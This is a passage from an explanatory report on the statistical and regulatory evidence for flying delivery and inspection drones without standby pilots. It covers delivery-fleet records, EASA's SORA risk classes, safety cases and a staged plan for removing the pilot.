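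The departments could not claim a rate of one crash in a million hours, because even the lower limit is about eight times that. The replays are evidence that the claim is false, though someone who saw only the record of zero accidents might have thought it merely unproven.

These limits take the replays as correct. The next table shows what happens if the simulator is wrong about some of the 12 interventions.

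| Interventions that would have been crashes | Best estimate without pilot | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 21,000 hours |
| 3 | 1 in 33,000 hours | 1 in 13,000 hours |
| 5 | 1 in 20,000 hours | 1 in 9,500 hours |
| 12 | 1 in 8,300 hours | 1 in 5,100 hours |

The last row doesn't depend on a simulator. If the log is complete, the drone would have crashed at most 12 times without the pilot, so a regulator who distrusts replays can still use the limit of one crash in 5,100 hours. That may be good enough for a light drone over an empty levee.

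The same record is weak evidence of how reliable the pilots are. They succeeded in all three rescue attempts, but pilots who succeed only 37% of the time would have a one in twenty chance of doing the same.

### The records of Zipline and Wing

Two delivery companies, Zipline and Alphabet's Wing, have flown far more than any fire department, with very few pilots per drone. The table shows their published figures as of November 2026.

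| | Zipline | Wing |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries worldwide | More than 2.5 million | More than 1 million |
| Distance | More than 140 million miles | No figure given |
| Flight hours | No figure given | No figure given |
| Drones per pilot | Up to 100 | Up to 32 or 100 in the US, 50 in Australia |
| US incidents on DroneXL's list | Two parachute landings | One crash |

The companies supplied the totals. The ratios come from slides that Zipline (2026) and Raju (*Wing Drone Delivery*, 2026) presented in May at a regional meeting of the UN's civil aviation agency. The trade outlet DroneXL compiled the incidents from news stories, videos and public records for its profiles *Zipline* (2026) and *Wing* (2026). DroneXL declines to calculate a rate because the totals and the incidents cover different periods and places.

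Zipline's record allows a rough calculation. DroneXL, citing FAA filings, gives the newer drone's cruising speed as about 47 miles per hour, while Zipline says 70. At those speeds, 140 million miles would take between two and three million hours. Zipline reports no serious injury in that time, so by the rule of three the rate of serious injuries is below about one per 700,000 to one per million hours, which few drone operators could show.

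Zipline's total combines flights made over ten years with changing software and two very different aircraft, including long-range flights in Africa. The company hasn't said how much of the total comes from the drone that now delivers to Texas suburbs. An hour without an injury over thinly populated country is weaker evidence that a drone is safe over a neighbourhood than an hour flown there would be.

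The result also depends on which events count as safety incidents. Zipline has described its record as without "a serious injury" in its *Safety Facts* and without "a safety incident" in an announcement of its US expansion. In July 2026 one of its drones came down by parachute on a residential street in Greenville, Texas, about three feet from a parked pickup. In September another landed in the southbound lanes of a highway in Cypress. Nobody was hurt. Zipline's *What is happening when a pod or drone lands by parachute* tells customers that such a landing is "part of our safety system working", which is fair, but something had to go wrong before the parachute opened. DroneXL asked for the causes and for the number of parachute landings per 1,000 flights, and Zipline's answers in September gave neither.

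Wing's record supports less. If its flights average ten minutes, a million deliveries is about 170,000 hours. Even if nobody had been hurt, the upper limit on the injury rate would be one injury per 56,000 hours. Wing didn't answer DroneXL's request for a list of incidents. DroneXL's own list has one, a drone that crashed and burned in Kemah, Texas, in March 2026, possibly after hitting a power line, though the summary at the top of the page still gives the count as zero.

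Official records have gaps as well. When an Amazon drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, the NTSB classed it as a "non-action event" and did not investigate, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. A count of injuries would also leave out the Amazon drone that hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, and started a small grass fire, as described in OECD's *Amazon AI Delivery Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building, Causing Property Damage* (2026). DroneXL's *Drone Delivery Tracker* (2026) lists nine incidents for Amazon, more than for the other two together. But FLYING reported in late 2025 that Amazon had given no delivery total since it passed 100 in 2023, so nobody outside the company can work out its rate of incidents per delivery.

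Neither company's published totals include interventions, so they don't show how much people contributed to these records. Zipline says that its staff monitor every flight but that no flight has joystick control or live video, so nobody is rescuing its drones by hand. Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver* says that its certified pilots make decisions about weather and air traffic. Even one pilot per 100 drones could make a difference. If an intervention takes three minutes, that pilot could make 20 an hour, or one for every five hours of flight. The FAA may know more, since its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) describes early small-scale operations as a way to gather data.

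The two fleets are therefore good evidence that a drone doesn't need its own pilot, but much weaker evidence that drones can fly safely with nobody watching, because neither company says it flies them that way.

### Ways to need fewer hours

Testing the parts separately can save the most time. With run-time assurance, for example, an accident requires two failures. To show that both happen together less than once in a million hours, a manufacturer could fly 3,000 hours without a controller failure, then provoke 3,000 failures on purpose and show that the backup handles every one. Each result supports a limit of one in 1,000, and multiplying them gives one in a million, for a thousandth of the flying. (The two limits hold together with at least 90% confidence rather than 95%.)

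The UK authority calls the second kind of trial an induced failure test and recommends it for equipment that works only when something else has failed. Flight hours alone would rarely exercise such equipment. The induced failures have to resemble real ones, including any fault that disables the controller and the monitor together.

Formal proof means showing mathematically that a program meets its specification in every case the mathematics covers. It can provide evidence about software that flying can't. The UK authority says that operating hours do not allow accurate analysis of software and some electronics, and asks for other methods, including model checking, a kind of automated proof. But proving that the geofence program is correct does not show that the motors and battery are reliable.

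An assessor can combine such evidence with flight hours. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from the assessor's confidence before testing and makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with it. Suppose design reviews and proofs make an assessor 90% confident that a drone crashes less than once in 10 million hours. The pessimistic assumption about the other 10% is that the rate is just above one crash per million hours, where it would be hardest to detect. Reaching 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours then takes about 830,000 hours without a crash, instead of three million from flight hours alone.

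An assessor who started with only 50% confidence would need 3.3 million hours of flying, slightly more than under the rule of three, while one who started with 95% would need none. The method is sound, but much of the argument is then about where the 90% came from, and the manufacturer has an interest in the answer.

A thousand simulated drones running in real time would complete three million hours in 125 days, but those hours would show only how often the software crashes in the simulator, which relies on guesses about wind, birds and trees. EASA lets manufacturers replace some flight hours with ground or laboratory tests if they show that confidence in the design is at least as high. It accepts simulation for testing emergency procedures only with proof that the simulator is valid for that purpose. Simulation is much better for finding faults than for showing that there are none, because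 a simulated crash that engineers can reproduce on a real drone is useful even if the other 10,000 runs were unrealistic.

Regulators can also require fewer flight hours by relying on the drone's design. Under EASA's *Means of compliance (MoC) for the design of UAS*, manufacturers at the 3,000-hour risk level now declare that their drones meet published design requirements, with flight-hour testing as an alternative.

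### What a software update does to the evidence

In December 2024, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon, cut power to its six propellers 217 feet above the ground. Four minutes later, a second one did the same at 183 feet. Wrong readings from their lidar (laser distance sensors) had caused both drones to register the flight as over, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). A recent software update had made the sensors more likely to give wrong readings, and the model lacked a backup sensor that its predecessor had. Claims Journal blamed rain, but according to FLYING, the NTSB's final report found none in the area. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the official probable cause, a wrong altitude indication "from a recent software update".

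No number of clean hours on the old software would have given warning of this, and a standby pilot would not have had time to help. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, takes the strict view that any change to the code invalidates the statistics. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for some road testing of every version.

EASA is a little more flexible. The manufacturer must freeze the design before the 3,000 hours begin. If it later changes the design, it must run extra tests to show that the earlier hours still count, and in extreme cases it must start again. A company commenting on the draft asked what would happen if a failure occurred after 2,000 hours. Under the final text, that depends on how well the manufacturer has identified the cause and how much it changes the design.

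Delivery companies don't work at that pace. Raju's slides refer to monthly software development at Wing. If Wing makes 3,000 ten-minute deliveries a day, each version flies about 15,000 hours before the next one replaces it. A month without accidents would show only that the accident rate is below one in 5,000 hours, and a strict assessor would restart the count the following month. Zipline sent its fleet an update in 2026 that changed how the drones fly their routes and left them with more battery on landing. The update was probably an improvement, but most of the 140 million miles came before it. Zipline asks regulators not to reset approvals for every new deployment, which is reasonable where only the location changes and nothing about the new location affects safety.

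An operator can reuse some evidence from the old version by arguing that the new one is no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* shows how to do this cautiously for a change of season, so that an assessor needs fewer new hours. This works only if the assumption is true, and an operator can be wrong about it. Amazon presumably did not expect its earlier update to make the drones worse. The FAA approved a corrective update in March 2025, and an Amazon spokesperson told DroneXL (2025) that the drones now use several sensor inputs, so that one bad lidar reading can't cause an accident. This is a reason to think the new version is better, and an assessor can check it.

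Before releasing an update, the manufacturer can also replay all 12 cases from the log of interventions on the new software. If one of the nine harmless cases now ends in a crash, the update has made something worse. Passing all 12 shows only that the old problems haven't returned, so the manufacturer should still send the update to a few drones first, with their pilots standing by.

For drones that photograph levees, the easiest way to gather the evidence may be to update the software less often. If 100 departments fly the same drone under the same procedures, they collect 13,300 flight hours a year on a single version if it is updated yearly, but only about 1,100 on each version if it is updated monthly. The UK authority may accept hours pooled across departments. New features for photographing levees can usually wait a year, but security fixes sometimes can't.

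## What an application without a standby pilot would contain

An application to fly without a standby pilot includes flight hours, but it also has to show who or what will do each of the pilot's jobs. Suppose a rural electricity company inspects 15 kilometres of power line with a 10-kilogram drone that is 1.5 metres across. The drone flies 60 metres above the ground at 10 metres per second, out of everyone's sight, and lands at a dock after 25 minutes. A pilot in the company's office watches each flight and can take over, and the company wants to fly without this pilot.

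### The route the FAA left open in 2013

In paragraph 17 of its 2013 notice, the FAA let applicants depart from its limits and procedures if they proposed an alternative method of compliance and supported it with a safety case. The applicant had to identify every hazard of the proposal and explain how it would reduce each one. The case had to cover at least:

1. the environment in which the aircraft would fly
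2. criteria for rating hazards, such as severity and likelihood
3. the airworthiness of the parts involved, including reliability data, backups and the effects of each failure
4. the aircraft's capabilities
5. flight data
6. accident data
7. emergency procedures
8. the roles and responsibilities of the pilot and crew

The eighth item assumes a crew. The electricity company would use it to explain who or what takes over the pilot's duties.

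Paragraph 17, read literally, covered every limit in the notice, including the requirement for direct pilot intervention. But an alternative method of compliance is another way of meeting a regulation, and the regulation making a pilot in command responsible for each flight stayed in force. The paragraph was better suited to replacing the observers who watch for other aircraft. Even then, the replacement equipment had to be certified and meet a safety standard written for airliners, or an equivalent, "regardless of its size". Few companies would have paid to meet those requirements for a 10-kilogram drone.

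The notice has since lapsed. The FAA cannot waive Part 107's requirement for a pilot who can direct the drone, so an American company would now need a formal exemption or possibly a section 927 waiver. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) lists that waiver in its timeline beside the final version of Part 108. Until Part 108 is in force, the company has to argue its own case, and European regulators give more detailed instructions for doing so.

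### How a safety case is built

A safety case begins with a claim, such as "flights along this line are acceptably safe without a standby pilot". The applicant divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The case also states the context in which the evidence applies, including the drone model, software version, route and weather limits.

*A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (Hunter, Gohar and colleagues, 2025) shows how much of a safety case can depend on the pilot. It presents two sample cases for small drones seeking entry to controlled airspace. In the first, the only evidence is the pilot's certificate and flight hours, because the researchers trust a qualified pilot to make the detailed checks. The second, for pilots without those qualifications, needs separate evidence about rain, visibility, temperature, wind and battery.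 If the drone's specifications don't mention rain, the researchers assume it can fly only in dry weather.

The electricity company is closer to the second situation, since it has no pilot whose judgement can replace the checks. But it needs a much longer list, because even the less experienced pilot in the sample case is there to handle problems in flight.

Writing a new case for every flight would be impractical. Hunter and colleagues counted 288,202 valid combinations of flight, vehicle, operator and weather in a model with only 51 features. They propose writing one general case with blanks to fill in for each flight. The company could fill them in every morning. If the forecast gusts exceeded the drone's limit, one of the claims would lack support and the drone would stay in its dock.

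### Europe's risk assessment

Most European applicants for an operational authorisation follow the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, a group of national regulators, wrote version 2.5, and EASA adopted a European edition in September 2025. The applicant rates the danger to people on the ground and in other aircraft, and together these ratings determine how much it must prove.

EASA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is fewer than one per 10 million hours where pilots are mainly responsible for keeping their aircraft apart, and fewer than one per billion hours where air traffic control separates them. EASA chose these figures so that drones would pose no greater risk to other people than crewed aircraft do.

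**Ground risk** depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density under the route, including a buffer on each side. Under the simplest rule, the buffer is as wide as the drone's flying height. Where there are fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, the company's drone has a ground risk class of 4. A parachute can lower the class by one point, or by two with stronger proof.

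EASA rates both how well the parachute works and how well the company can prove it, and bases the credit on the lower rating. An excellent parachute supported only by the company's word therefore earns no credit. Because a drone drifts under a parachute, the company would also have to widen its buffer, and the wider strip might include a denser group of houses.

**Air risk** has four classes, from class a, where crewed aircraft are extremely rare, to class d, where encounters are most likely. Class b, where an encounter is unlikely but possible, is more realistic than class a for a drone flying beside a power line. The company might claim class a because the drone stays close to an obstacle, but that would be hard to defend because helicopters inspect power lines too.

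The two ratings together determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), which runs from I to VI, and the operator has to prove more at higher levels.

| Flight | Ground class | Air class | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland, no parachute | 4 | b | III |
| Farmland, proven parachute | 3 | b | II |
| Land closed to the public | 1 | b | II |
| Farmland, busier airspace | 4 | c | IV |
| Route includes a village of 400 people per km², no parachute | 5 | b | IV |

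Flying over even a few hundred metres of village would raise the SAIL for the whole route. At SAIL IV, EASA has to verify the design, whereas up to SAIL III the national authority may accept a statement from the designer. The company would do better to end the automatic flight before the village and inspect the rest of the route with a pilot who can see the drone.

A rough calculation shows why SAIL III suits the farmland flight. Suppose the drone loses control once in 1,000 hours, and each crash kills anyone within an area of 20 square metres. With 50 people per square kilometre, all outdoors, the expected number of deaths per hour is

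(1/1,000) × (50/1,000,000) × 20 = 1/1,000,000

which is right at the target. If a parachute prevents nine in ten of these deaths, the drone can lose control once in 100 hours and still meet it.

By the same calculation, removing the pilot could make an operation miss the SAIL III figure even if the drone and route stay the same. Suppose the drone loses control once in 2,000 hours with a pilot, which comfortably meets the figure, and the pilot prevents 60% of the losses of control that would otherwise happen. Without the pilot, it would lose control once in 800 hours, which is too often to meet the figure.

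The company must also consider where a runaway drone might go. It averages the population density over the surrounding area, out to the distance the drone can fly in three minutes or five kilometres, whichever is greater. If a nearby town raises the average above 500 people per square kilometre, the company may need stronger proof of its geofence after a parachute lowers the operation from SAIL III to SAIL II.

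### Safety objectives that assume a crew

The SAIL determines how thoroughly the operator must show that it meets 17 safety objectives, on matters such as maintenance, the radio link and bad weather. Six of them concern decisions or mistakes that people make during the operation.

| Objective | Proof at SAIL II | Proof at SAIL III | What it would cover without a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew trained and current | Low | Medium | Duty managers and route planners |
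| Crew members coordinate | Low | Medium | Shift changes and calls for help |
| Crew fit to work | Low | Medium | Fatigue among duty managers |
| Automatic protection from human error | None | Low | Unsafe speeds or heights in a flight plan |
| Safe recovery from human error | None | Low | A wrong route or obstacle height |
| Suitable controls and displays | Low | Low | The planning screen and stop button |

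All of these objectives would still apply without a standby pilot. EASA counts everyone whose duties are essential to safe operation as remote crew, so a duty manager would have to meet the training and fitness requirements. Human errors would occur in planning rather than at the controls. A planner who enters a pylon's height incorrectly can cause a crash days later, when nobody is monitoring the flight.

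At SAIL II, the company would not have to show the authority that it had designed the drone for system safety and reliability. That lower standard of proof may be reasonable when a pilot can deal with some failures, but the company is asking the authority to rely on the drone instead. The company should therefore provide the SAIL III evidence about the design even if its parachute qualifies it for SAIL II. EASA has extra guidance for new or complex SAIL II designs that have very little operating experience.

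The SORA allows for flights in which a remote pilot cannot intervene, but EASA defines an operation as under control when the remote crew can manage the situation without immediate danger to anyone. The company has to explain what "manage" means when the crew is a duty manager who may not be looking at the drone. It could reasonably answer that the drone can land safely by itself from every point on the route, and that the manager learns when it has done so.

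A national authority might still object that the drone is too simple. EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020) describes an autonomous drone as one that uses AI to cope with all kinds of unforeseen emergencies. If a drone only follows a set route, EASA considers it essential that a pilot can take over in situations the drone was not programmed for. Under the regulation, however, an operation is autonomous whenever the pilot cannot intervene, so the power-line flight could be legally autonomous without meeting EASA's description. Adding AI to meet that description would make the drone harder to verify. The company has a better argument if it restricts the flights so that few unforeseen situations can arise.

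EASA recommends that operators show the authority their risk ratings before collecting the detailed evidence. The company should raise the lack of a standby pilot at that stage, before it pays for tests.

### Replacing the pilot's duties

The table allocates the remote pilot's tasks for the power-line flight. The European Commission requires this allocation for autonomous operations, and the CAA's *UAS.SPEC.050 Responsibilities of the UAS operator* requires it in the United Kingdom.

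| Pilot's duty | Substitute | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to fly | A duty manager releases the flights, and software blocks a launch outside set limits | Tests at each limit, and a comparison with past decisions by pilots | Local events that nobody reported |
| Watch for aircraft | A receiver for position broadcasts, plus cameras or radar | Trials with and without broadcasts, including a helicopter following the line | Aircraft that are hard to detect against trees or hills |
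| Monitor position | Two independent position sources and a geofence | Tests with jammed, frozen and drifting signals | New obstacles missing from the map |
| Respond to faults | A monitor that orders a landing, and a parachute with its own battery | Deliberate failures of motors, sensors and computers, and replays of pilots' interventions | Combinations of faults that nobody tested |
| End the flight | Surveyed landing sites, and a land command for the duty manager | Landings from every part of the route, with and without the radio link | A person or vehicle on the site |
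| Talk to air traffic control | The duty manager answers a dedicated phone and can move or land the drone | Timed drills, including two calls at once | Delay while the manager finds the right drone |

The FAA's task-by-task approach to automation supports dividing the work this way, and the agency recommends breaking a broad task such as navigation into smaller ones where necessary. A company that writes only "the autopilot replaces the pilot" would hide the tasks that have no substitute.

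Keeping a lookout for other aircraft is the hardest duty to replace. If the company kept observers along the line, EASA would accept them as protection against collisions in any class of airspace. Without them, the company must show that its equipment can detect an aircraft, choose a response, carry it out and check the result. At low altitude, EASA expects most drones in class b to avoid traffic by descending quickly to a height where crewed aircraft never fly. There may be no such height beside a power line, because a helicopter crew may be inspecting the wires and a crop duster may be spraying the field below.

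The company can remove part of this risk without better sensors. It knows when its own helicopter contractors are working, so it can keep the drone docked on those days. It can also ask farmers along the route to report spraying dates. It can't schedule an air ambulance, so it would still need a detector that finds aircraft whether or not they broadcast their position.

The EU regulation also gives the remote pilot a broad duty to end the flight, which applies whenever continuing might endanger people, animals, property or the environment. A pilot watching the video might notice horses bolting from the noise and turn the drone away, but the monitor would not react. The company could route the drone around known paddocks, but the route could still pass over horses that a farmer had moved the night before.

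Air traffic control would seldom call about a rural flight at 60 metres, but an application without a standby pilot should still name someone who can answer for the company and show that this person knows where every drone is. In 2013, the FAA allowed only the pilot in command and supplemental pilots to speak to controllers unless it approved someone else.

### Removing the pilot in stages

The company can replace the standby pilot's duties in stages. The stages in the next table are a proposal, not existing law. They draw on the SORA, the FAA's categories of automation and the European rules on assigning duties. The time limits and flight hours are illustrative.

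| Stage | Who is on duty | Conditions for entering | Conditions for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pilot at the controls | One pilot per drone, watching throughout | An ordinary authorisation, and working flight recorders | Stop flying after an unexplained loss of control |
| 2. Pilot on call | One pilot per drone, nearby but free to do other work | 1,000 hours at stage 1, with every intervention replayed, and a drone that can land safely without help | The pilot takes over two minutes to answer, or a serious fault causes no alert |
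| 3. One supervisor for several aircraft | One qualified pilot for two drones, later four | 3,000 hours at stage 2 with no loss of control and no necessary intervention, and drills with all drones in trouble at once | An alert waits over two minutes, or a drone needs rescuing |
| 4. No one assigned to a flight | A duty manager for the whole operation | 3,000 hours at stage 3 to the same standard, then unwatched flights over closed land | Any loss of control, missed aircraft or failed stop command |

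In stage 2, the pilot is on call and cannot rescue the drone from a sudden fault, because the drone flies 1.2 kilometres in two minutes. The drone has to stop or land by itself, and the pilot then decides what to do next. In the FAA's terms, the automation has to move from "supervised" to "alternative" before the pilot stops watching. An on-call pilot also gets less practice, so "hold" and "land" buttons would be safer than control sticks for a drone that nobody can see.

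The 3,000-hour requirements come from applying the rule of three to SAIL III's limit of one loss of control in 1,000 hours. Each necessary intervention counts as a failure so that a good pilot can't hide a drone's unreliability. Even a drone that needed rescuing once in 10,000 hours would have a 26% chance of needing it in any 3,000 hours. The company therefore needs either a drone that is much better than the minimum or enough time for repeated attempts.

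Ten drones each flying three hours a day would complete 3,000 hours in 100 days, while a single drone would take almost three years. A small company might reasonably stop at stage 2 or share data with other companies that fly the same drone under the same procedures. Even 6,000 clean hours would provide little evidence about the risk of a mid-air collision, so the detection trials have to come before stage 2.

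Some stages fit existing rules better than others. In the United States, the hospital in Paterson already has approval for an arrangement close to stage 3, but stage 4 would need an exemption or perhaps a section 927 waiver. In Europe, applicants now state on the application form the maximum number of drones per pilot and whether several pilots will share a fleet, according to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025). Stage 2 may cause more difficulty there, because under EU law the pilot of an automatic flight is expected to monitor its course. The authority might therefore treat a pilot who does other work as if no pilot were assigned.

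The company would also need an updated authorisation whenever it made a significant change to the operation or its safeguards. Some European organisations hold a light UAS operator certificate, which can let them approve their own operations. Even so, an outside authority should approve the move to stage 4, because the company would save money by deciding that it was ready.

### Making it possible to go back

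Under the 2013 notice, the FAA did not suspend a certificate automatically and tried to discuss the problem with the operator first. That is fair when a regulator may shut down an entire programme. For a move back by one stage, an automatic rule would work better, because managers will have reasons to call each incident a special case. The company can argue for returning to the later stage once it has found the cause.

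The pressure to relax the rule will be greatest after a storm, when the company urgently needs to find broken wires. The wind will still be close to the limit, and fallen trees will have changed the landing sites. If a drone fails to detect a helicopter then, the fleet should still go back to stage 3, even if this delays repairs.

When one automated duty fails, the company can sometimes return only that duty to a person. If the aircraft detector misses a glider, observers can watch the sky while the software keeps navigating. But if the flight computer freezes, the company has less reason to trust the automation with any duty that depends on that computer, and the whole operation should go back to having a standby pilot.

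Returning to an earlier stage also requires pilots. A company that dismissed them at stage 4 could only ground the fleet, which is safe but makes managers more likely to dispute that it is necessary. In 2013, the FAA generally required a pilot to have made at least three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days. Keeping four pilots to that standard would take 12 short flights a quarter. The company should also have them practise with simulated failures, because routine take-offs provide little practice in rescuing a drone.

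Drones that receive a software update should also return to stage 1, unless the company can show that the old evidence still applies.

### Command at the last stage

At stage 4 no one is assigned to a particular flight, but a duty manager is working whenever a drone is in the air. Respondents to a survey by Hunter and colleagues on automated entry to airspace doubted the use of AI and stressed the importance of a human on the loop. The duty manager would have less contact with each flight than that phrase usually implies. To remain in command, the manager needs authority over launches and a way to stop the fleet, and someone has to review what happened.

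Authority to launch means the drones stay docked until the manager releases them. The manager checks the weather, the helicopter schedule and any messages from farmers, then approves the day's routes. The approval should expire after a few hours, so that the drones don't keep launching all day if the manager falls ill or forgets about them. The software may block an approved flight but should never override the manager's refusal.

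A fleet-wide stop orders every drone to land at its nearest safe site. It should not cut the motors. The manager also needs to be able to land a single drone, because landing all ten to make room for one helicopter could mean nine unnecessary landings. A stop command can't reach a drone that has lost its link, so the lost-link procedure has to end in a safe landing too. The company should test the stop regularly in flight, because a command that works in the office may not reach a drone behind a hill.

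The stop also gives an attacker a way to bring down the whole fleet. EASA left the detailed cybersecurity requirements out of its edition of the SORA because it thought them disproportionate. It does recommend a vulnerability assessment, particularly above SAIL III. The power-line flight is below that level, but the company should do the assessment anyway.

The stop may also change the operation's legal status. If the manager can redirect a drone at any time, a European authority might consider the manager its remote pilot, in which case the operation would not be autonomous. It is less clear whether a manager who can only order a landing would count as a remote pilot. The application should describe exactly what the manager can do and ask the authority which rules apply. Removing the stop just to fit the definition of autonomy would make the flights less safe.

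Review has to cover ordinary flights as well as alerts, because the drone's records may not show a problem that its software failed to recognise. Suppose a reviewer watches the video from 20 randomly chosen flights a month, which takes a little over eight hours. A problem that occurs on one flight in 20, such as passing too close to a new barn, has a 64% chance of appearing in the sample. A problem that occurs on one flight in 1,000 has a 2% chance, so the company also needs a phone number that farmers and pilots can call to report problems.

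The European Commission requires holders of the light UAS operator certificate to have an independent function that monitors compliance and reports to an accountable manager. The electricity company could use the same arrangement without holding the certificate. The reviewer should be able to return the operation to the previous stage without the consent of the manager whose budget would pay for the pilots.
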